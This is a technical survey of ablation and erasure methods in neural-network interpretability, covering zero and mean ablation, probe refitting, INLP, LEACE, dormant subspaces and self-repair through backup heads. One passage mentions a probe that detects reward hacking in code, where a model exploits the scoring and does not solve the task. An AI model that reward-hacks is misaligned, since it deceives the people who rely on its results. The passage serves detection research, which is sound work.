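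Projection is zero ablation of one coordinate, so it can spoof in the same way. If plural subjects have a coordinate of 5 and singular ones 3, a coordinate of 0 belongs to neither. In a test of methods that read predictions from intermediate layers, Li and Janson use a version that keeps the mean activation *μ*:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

This sets the coordinate to its average, 4 in the example, and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

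Sparse autoencoders add another complication because they reproduce activations only approximately. The exact relation is *h = Dz + ε*, where *ε* is the reconstruction error. If a researcher sets some units to zero and passes on only the new reconstruction, the model loses *ε* as well, and some of the damage may come from that. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, add the error back. For a set *S* of removed units, with *z⁻ˢ* as the weights after those in *S* are set to zero, the edit is

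$$h' = D z^{-S} + \varepsilon = h - \sum_{i\in S} z_i\, d_i$$

This subtraction removes only the chosen units' contributions. Tiwari and colleagues used the same method for their truth experiment. Elsewhere in their paper, Hoang and colleagues instead run the model on two reconstructions, one with the unit and one without it, and compare the outputs. This also isolates the unit, but it starts from the reconstruction, which later layers may process differently from the original activation.

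Zero is a more natural replacement value for an SAE unit than for an attention head, because most SAE units are at zero on most text. This justification is weaker for units that are active on nearly every prompt in the task being studied.

### When the choice decides the finding

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits of heads and MLPs in five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. At their main setting, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and by 36.3% under mean ablation.

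One reason for such agreement is that some activations average close to zero, which makes zero and mean ablation nearly identical. This was true of five of the seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where the correlation between the two sets of accuracy drops was at least 0.988. It was 0.766 for Gemma 3 and 0.541 for GPT-2 XL, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. Using means instead of zeros changed the accuracy drop more for the random control units than for the selected units. With zeros, ablating the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. With means, the drops were 7.88% and 5.82%, so the gap shrank by about two thirds. The paper describes its mean as an average over all units in all layers, which may be far from a particular unit's usual value.

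The choice of ablation method can also change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons that contributed most to language tasks in Qwen2.5 32B. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points under counterfactual ablation but by only 6.2 under mean ablation, and accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point with either method. If one team used counterfactual ablation on a small model and another used mean ablation on a large one, they could report a threefold difference in effect size even if the two models worked in the same way.

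In an informal experiment, a hobbyist found that zeroing an attention head's output and replacing it with its mean had opposite effects. He trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and picked out a unit that becomes active when a word repeats, as in "Never stop. Never break." Zeroing the output of attention head 3 in that layer cut the unit's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the unit. Replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and doing the same to any other head in the layer changed it by at most about 14%. Zeroing may have pushed later computation out of its normal range, or the head may add a steady amount that the unit depends on.

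Mean ablation doesn't settle the matter either. The hobbyist took the mean over prompts that all contained a repetition. If the head signals repetition on all of them, the mean contains some of that signal, so mean ablation doesn't fully remove it. When he ablated another head, a different unit in the same SAE fell by about 30% under both methods, so the methods sometimes agree. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and he did not try resampling.

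### Ablating the intended head

A head ablation can also go wrong because the code removes something other than the head. In GPT-2, each attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads, *u₁* to *u₁₂*, side by side and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection:

$$\mathrm{Attn} = [u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_{12}]\, W_O$$

The projection matrix mixes the heads, so each number in the result may include contributions from all of them. For example, if two heads output 3 and 1, a projection that returns their sum and difference gives (4, 2). Setting the first head's output to zero before the projection gives (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives (0, 2), and the 2 still depends on the first head.

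Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the wrong ablation and the correct one had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. A failure to replicate a head's effect in another model may therefore result from a difference in the ablation code.

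Measuring accuracy could also have hidden the effects. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, and at that level a head can matter a lot without changing the top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

### Why the controls have to match

Because removing almost any part of a network may do some damage, Li and Subramani build a matched random control into their measure of necessity:

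$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after control ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy without ablation}}$$

The control is a random set of heads and MLPs from outside the circuit, with as many of each as the circuit has. If accuracy is 100% normally, 70% after the control ablation and 20% after the circuit ablation, necessity is 0.5, even though the circuit ablation lowers accuracy by 80 points.

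Some layers may be more fragile than others, so a control should match the layers of the removed parts as well as their number. Huang therefore compared five selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers as the selected heads. Huang picked the five on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, because some heads reach the top of a noisy ranking by chance. On the test half, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for heads drawn from the whole model and 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers, and no draw of either kind reached 0.412.

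The comparison with random heads shows that these heads matter more than most, but not that they are specific to copying. Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying, and the difference did not clearly exceed that of random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274), though the same comparison showed a clear difference in DistilGPT2. Li and Subramani tested specificity by ablating circuits found for other tasks. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. A random control would not have revealed this, because the circuits share parts used in many tasks.

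The size of the change matters too. In experiments on image classifiers, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared each mean ablation with a control of the same size. Mean ablation adds *Δ = μ − h* to a block's output. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order at the same place, so the change has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

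MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, which move information between positions in a different way. In its smallest version, the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage as the real ones, with an average difference over all blocks between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage, so the test can detect a difference. The near-match in MambaVision is partly because removing one of its blocks does only 0.34 points of damage on average, which leaves little room for a gap. A single shuffle would have been an unreliable control, since the best and worst of ten shuffles of the same block typically differed by 0.17 points.

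Hoang and colleagues got a clear positive result in Gemma 2 2B, using a task in which the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" might go with "find", and the model has to return "find" when both words appear in a longer list. In one SAE at layer 12, nine units were active on at least 90% of the examples and met the same threshold across most versions of the task. The researchers removed all nine at the last position of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error. They tested only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed each of 20 random sets of nine other units with similar activation frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

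The comparison rules out the possibility that removing any nine comparably active units would do the same damage. It doesn't exactly match the total size of the change, because nine equal contributions add up to three times the length when they point the same way as when they are perpendicular. It also doesn't show that each unit is necessary or that the set serves only this task. The paper's reported overlap implies that four of the nine are also among the five units the researchers found for a copying task. Removing the selected units did more damage than removing the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE tested, though sometimes by a small margin. In the weakest case, accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

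## When the removed information is still in the layer

A matched control shows whether an ablation does unusual damage, but not whether it removes the feature. Suppose a layer stores a binary label *y* twice, so that *h = (y, y)*, and a probe reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives *h′ = (0, y)*. The original probe now fails, but a new probe can read *y* from the second coordinate just as well. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result shows whether *y* is necessary, because *y* was still in the layer in both cases.

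Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses this example to motivate a check that requires one extra probe. After the ablation, the researcher trains a new probe on the ablated activations at the same layer. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, the ablation has not removed the information.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require an answer at every position. In the parity task, the network receives a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the network outputs which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open, up to 10. The main networks had four layers, 128 numbers per activation and fewer than a million parameters. The five architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two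 recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU.

In nearly every run, the refitted probes were about as accurate as the originals. On the bracket task, probe accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. On parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 at Mamba's last layer. Of 60 runs across all tasks and architectures, 58 ended within 0.02 of their original probe accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba runs on parity, and accuracy changed much in only one of them. A probe for more than two classes uses several directions, and new probes recovered the label even after Jiang deleted all of those directions.

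The same deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on brackets but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Without the refit check, a researcher might have concluded that the networks depend on the bracket count but not on the parity. The size of the parity effect is uncertain because an appendix lists losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar failure with a truth probe in a language model. Removing the probe's direction had no clear effect on behaviour, but the label remained fully readable from the other directions. With two, four or eight directions removed, a new probe scored 0.59–0.61 at layer 32, close to the level for shuffled labels, but still scored 0.91–1.00 at layer 24. The paper calls the ablation result uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion from it.

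Removing SAE units can fail in the same way. Tiwari and colleagues tested a published probe for reward hacking in code, where a model exploits the scoring instead of solving the task. Removing the SAE units aligned with this probe changed the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction but barely changed them on the original activations. Most of the probe's signal therefore seems to lie outside the removed units.

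Jiang also found other reasons why a single-direction result can be uninterpretable. In a pretrained Mamba model, activations for parity varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction therefore changed the activations very little, and the resulting loss of 0.02% doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. The choice of layer can also create a false difference between runs. In the small Mamba networks, probes for brackets reached perfect accuracy at several layers, so the layer was selected as best by chance. It was layer 2 in two runs, where ablation caused a 12–14% loss, and layer 3 in the other two, where ablation caused no loss.

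### Deleting directions until no probe works

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the method Lasri and colleagues used to delete grammatical number from BERT, removes a label more thoroughly. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, and repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP and already noted that one projection isn't enough, because other directions often carry part of the same information. Jiang measures how much of that information remains and how much it changes the conclusion.

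When Jiang removed whole subspaces from the small networks, the parity and permutation results reversed. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity and brackets and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions.

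| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance, which is 0.5 for parity and about 0.09 for brackets. The removal was therefore often incomplete, and Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces match the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the change, which could explain some of the gap.

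In one small Mamba run, by contrast, a new linear probe scored 0.514 on parity, about chance, after 23 directions were deleted from the last layer, but the network still solved the task. Its answer depends only on that layer's activations, so they must still have carried parity in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

The layer where the probe was most accurate sometimes differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. On the bracket task, accuracy peaked at layer 11 in Pythia-160M and damage peaked at layer 7. The corresponding layers were 22 and 9 in Pythia-410M, and 23 and 19 in Mamba-130M. In Mamba, the loss was 46.3% at layer 19 but only 0.67% at layer 23. Jiang reports a difference in every pretrained model tested, but this holds only for the bracket task. On parity and permutations, both peaks were at Pythia-160M's last layer, though the losses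 there were small.

These layer comparisons delete a single direction, so they measure sensitivity to that direction, not necessity. They also provide little evidence about the effect of scale. The peak loss on brackets was 30.2% in Pythia-160M and 21.2% in Pythia-410M, with standard deviations of 19.0 and 23.0 points, and Jiang did not ablate any larger model.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main comparison, the word was visible in the input, and accuracy without removal was about 94%.

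| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
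| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.085, but six properties are too few to rule out a substantial relationship. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP deleted almost the whole space and random deletion did nearly as much damage.

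To check whether removing a property had damaged other information, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% when the removed property was the broad part of speech, but only to 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

How much a property mattered also depended on the word and the layer. When the target word was masked, removing information about its broad part of speech lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. For masked words, information about the start of a phrase mattered most at layers 5 and 7. A null result at the last layer can therefore mean that the model used the information earlier.

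### Removing a label with one edit

INLP can delete more than necessary because a probe's direction isn't always the best one to remove. In the earlier activation *h = (N + U, U)*, a probe cancels the unrelated *U* to recover grammatical number *N*. Deleting the probe's direction, *(1, −1)/√2*, gives *(N/2 + U, N/2 + U)*, which spreads number into the second coordinate, which had none before. A second round of INLP removes the rest of *N* but also deletes *U*, which the model may need for something else.

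| Edit of *(N + U, U)* | Result | Linear information about *N* | Effect on *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's direction | *(N/2 + U, N/2 + U)* | Remains | Kept |
| INLP, two rounds | *(0, 0)* | Removed | Lost |
| Delete the difference in means | *(0, U)* | Removed | Kept in one coordinate |
| LEACE | *(U, U)* | Removed | Kept |

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, calculates the edit directly instead of training one probe after another. Among all edits *r* that apply a linear map and add a constant, it selects the one that changes the activations least on average while leaving them uncorrelated with the label *Z*:

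$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\,\|r(h)-h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(h), Z)=0$$

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the solution as

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

where *μ* is the mean activation and *Σ* is the covariance matrix. Reading from the right, the formula rescales the activations so that their variance is equal in all directions, uses *P* to pick out the part that correlates with the label, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it. In the example, this means estimating *N* as the difference between the coordinates and subtracting it from the first coordinate only. Fitting the edit requires labels, but applying it to new text does not.

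For a label with two values, zero correlation means that both classes have the same average activation. Deleting the direction between the two class averages also makes them equal, but usually changes the activations more than LEACE does. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single deletion blocked linear probes for gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between words less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that both methods were more targeted than INLP. According to *MidSteer* (2026), deleting a steering direction is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, but the two can differ on ordinary activations.

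Removing one direction can therefore erase a binary label linearly, if it is the right direction. In the *(y, y)* example, deleting *(1, 1)/√2* removes both copies. Parity is also binary, so removing Jiang's subspaces of up to 256 directions deleted far more than linear erasure requires. LEACE would test more narrowly whether the models depend on parity, although it might leave more non-linear information behind.

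### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Suppose that *h = (a, b)*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the label is the product *ab*. Both classes have mean *(0, 0)*, so LEACE changes nothing, and no linear probe does better than chance. But a network can compute the label exactly by multiplying the coordinates, and a later MLP layer might do so.

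BERT's later layers could often recover information removed from an earlier layer. In the test with visible words, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove the broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers after it. Those probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than probes on the intact model. INLP had removed the information a linear probe could read at the edited layer, but later layers could still derive the part of speech from what remained.

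Non-linear erasers also have limits. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which an edit that blocked one kind of non-linear probe did not block another.

The choice of measure also matters in the refit check. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can have an AUROC above chance even when both classes have the same mean. For example, if positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and negative examples always score 0, both means are 0. But a positive example outranks a negative one three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

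### Removing too little or too much

An intervention can leave part of the target information in place, damage other information, or both. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both errors in BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The intervention targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and was supposed to leave the number of "keys" unchanged. The researchers trained separate validation probes for the two numbers, on data where neither predicted the other.

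Completeness measures how close the target probe comes to the intended result. If *p* is the probability that this probe gives to "plural" after the edit, then

$$\text{completeness} = \begin{cases} 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5| & \text{for an edit that removes number} \\ p & \text{for an edit that changes singular to plural} \end{cases}$$

A removal that leaves *p* at 0.9 therefore has a completeness of only 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the edit affects the other property. If the second probe's probability of "plural" changes from *q* to *q′*, then

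$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{|q'-q|}{\max(q,\,1-q)}$$

Selectivity here is a different measure from the one Hewitt and Liang used for control tasks. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method must do well on both to score highly. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
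|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Reverses number, using INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses number, using a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Stronger edits tended to be more complete but less selective. More complete edits usually had a larger effect on verb choice, and most settings of AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about a feature just because one used a less complete edit.

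However, INLP's low completeness doesn't prove that grammatical number remained in the activations. The validation probes were trained only on ordinary activations, which contain grammatical number, so they may have assigned a high probability to singular or plural when the correct output was 50%. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely explanation. Training a new probe on the edited activations tests more directly whether the information remains, but a fixed probe may better indicate what the model's later layers can extract, since their weights are also fixed.

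The methods' ranking is less settled than the trade-off. In the 2024 version, non-linear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) later described non-linear edits in their abstract as almost always more reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied these measures to models as different in size as Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Comparing models of different sizes requires such scores for every model, because the same procedure may erase more in one than in another.

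### A direction the model does not normally use

An edit can also change the output as intended by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input *x*. It has three hidden units, *h = (x, 0, x)*, and its output is

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit carries *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The third carries *x* to the output. Take an input of 1, for which *h = (1, 0, 1)*, and patch in the value from an input of 5 along *(1, 1, 0)/√2*, a direction that combines the first two units. The result is *(3, 2, 1)*, and the output is 5. Patching either of those units alone would not have changed the output, but patching along the combined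 direction makes it look as if the network stores its input there.

Deleting this direction is just as misleading. For any *x*, it turns *(x, 0, x)* into *(x/2, −x/2, x)*, and the output becomes 0. Deleting the third unit, which does carry the signal, also makes the output 0. A large drop can therefore come from disturbing a dormant pathway while the original signal remains intact.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. They used optimisation to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, increased the logit difference by 8%.

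To find out why, they split the direction into two parts. The MLP converts 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Patching only the part of the direction in those dimensions (the disconnected part) had no effect, and patching only the rest reduced the logit difference by 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore depended on patching both parts together. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and patching it without its disconnected part still reduced it by 127.5%.

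Checking the size of the edit can miss the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the edit along a direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations, so its size need not look unusual. A larger effect than patching the whole activation isn't decisive either, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also exceeded the full-stream patch's effect of 123.6%.

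The paper also reports that Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this defence is weaker for GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also acknowledge that an MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in so many layers.

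Under either interpretation, the patch shows that the direction can control the output. It takes separate evidence to show whether the direction carries the signal when nobody intervenes.

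## When other components make up for the loss

Even an ablation that removes a component's entire contribution may not show how large that contribution was. Later layers then receive a different input, and their outputs may change in ways that offset part of the damage. Researchers call this effect self-repair, though the term doesn't imply that the model detects the damage.

### Direct effect and total effect

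The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logit of the correct next token is also a sum. Let *cᵢ* be the output of component *i* at the last position, and let *w* be the vector that converts the stream into the correct token's logit. If the final rescaling step stays fixed at its value for the prompt, then

$$\text{logit} = \sum_i w\cdot c_i + \text{constant}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call *w · cᵢ* the component's direct effect. It leaves out any help the component gives by supplying input to later components. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later layers respond. Self-repair is the difference between the observed change and the change in the direct effect (DE):

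$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text reduces the direct effect to about zero, so the logit would fall by 0.5 if later layers didn't respond. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head's output.

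Because of self-repair, ablating the same mechanism can give different results in different models. Suppose that a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on the logit in both a small and a large model, and that later components offset 20% of the loss in the small model and 70% in the large one. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.8 in the small model and by 0.3 in the large one. If ablating matched random heads lowers the logit by up to 0.4 in either model, the head's effect exceeds that of the random heads only in the small model. A researcher might conclude that the large model doesn't use the head, even though the head makes the same direct contribution in both models.

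### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small's task with John and Mary. Earlier work identified three name-mover heads that copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that do more of this copying when the name movers are missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

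To test whether this rise supported the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response had been maintaining part of it. This further drop is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backup heads' direct contribution, possibly because other components responded in turn.

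Ablating one component at a time can miss both the main component and its backup. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, in which *q* is the main component's signal, *b* is the backup's, and both normally equal 1. In simplified form, the output is

$$Y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

| Removed | Output *Y* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Main component (*q* = 0) | 1 |
| Backup (*b* = 0) | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

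Each component looks unnecessary by itself, and in the intact model nothing distinguishes the backup from an irrelevant component. Conditional co-ablation therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set *S* of main components. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

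*z₀* denotes the intact model's logits, the other subscripts show which components are missing, and *ℰ* measures how much the logits change, with more weight on likely tokens. In the small example, the effect of removing the backup grows from 0 to 1, while the effect of removing an irrelevant component stays at 0.

Gong and colleagues used the scores to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers. Ranking by single ablation separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.603, not far above chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and co-ablation reached 0.941. Removing three other heads that caused similar damage at a similar depth, instead of the name movers, gave only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers.

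The comparison somewhat favours co-ablation, because researchers originally identified the backups by how they changed after the name movers were removed. A score close to that original criterion reached 0.971. Co-ablation also requires researchers to know the main components in advance, which is difficult in a model that nobody has mapped.

Evidence outside this task is weaker. In 12 tests covering four types of head, the co-ablation score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123. Gong and colleagues also applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight models from other families. Circuits completed with the selected heads did better than those completed with random heads in all eight models, and better than those completed with the model's next-strongest induction heads in five.

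### A behaviour can survive without repair

A behaviour that survives ablation does not by itself establish self-repair. In *From Correlation to Cause*, removing fifteen name-selective units from GPT-2 left accuracy at 98.4%, the same as removing five. The logit difference fell from 3.71 in the intact model to 3.33. The paper concludes that the model has redundant pathways, but it did not measure whether later components changed.

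The effect is small largely because it is averaged over prompts for all 16 names. The ten most selective units each belonged to a different name, and removing one lowers the margin by about 0.67 only on prompts whose answer is that unit's name. If each name is the answer equally often, removing all ten should lower the average margin by about 0.67 × 10/16 = 0.42, and the observed drop was 0.39. The margin on a prompt starts at almost 4, so a drop of 0.67 rarely changes the answer.

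Repair may already have reduced the effect of removing each unit, but it isn't needed to explain the fifteen-unit result, because the ablation may have left much of the information about names in the layer. The fifteen units accounted for only 30.7% of the variation in the layer's activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. To attribute the remaining accuracy to repair, the researcher would have to show that later components contributed more after the ablation than before it.

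### Whole layers and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for such changes in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with what it produced on other prompts. In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the original answer after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the remaining attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation.

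In most layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect on most prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they assumed that an ablation would remove a layer's own contribution and also damage the layers that depend on it. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might teach it to cope with missing ones. However, the compensation was only partial on average, and the paper describes its worked examples as largely anecdotal. The paper studied only one model, so it doesn't show whether compensation varies with model size.

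Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from the Pile for each model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, including models as small as Pythia-160M and as large as Llama-7B.

The amount of repair varied widely between heads and tokens. Some Pythia-410M heads that showed repair on average had none on certain tokens. On other tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. An average over many prompts can therefore hide opposite effects. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair will seldom change which components a researcher includes in a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest. They think the risk is greater for borderline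 components, which may meet the threshold for inclusion in one model but not in another.

### Rescaling and erasure

One source of self-repair is the final rescaling step, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number *S′*, which amplifies everything that remains. If no attention or MLP layer follows the head, the change in the logit is

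$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02, the first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that model's last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though only the rescaling step could change in response. Rushing and Nanda found that, across many layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average when they limited each token's value to between 0% and 100%. They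 treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratios were too extreme to interpret without those limits.

Rescaling explains less of the repair in some other experiments. When Gong and colleagues kept the scale fixed, the effect of the known backup heads still grew about 80% as much as when the scale could change, and co-ablation separated these heads from the others even better, with an AUROC of 0.983.

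A second source of self-repair is erasure. Suppose that an early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has replaced the early one's contribution. Copy suppression heads can have this effect.

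Rushing and Nanda found similar behaviour in single MLP neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The responsible neurons varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

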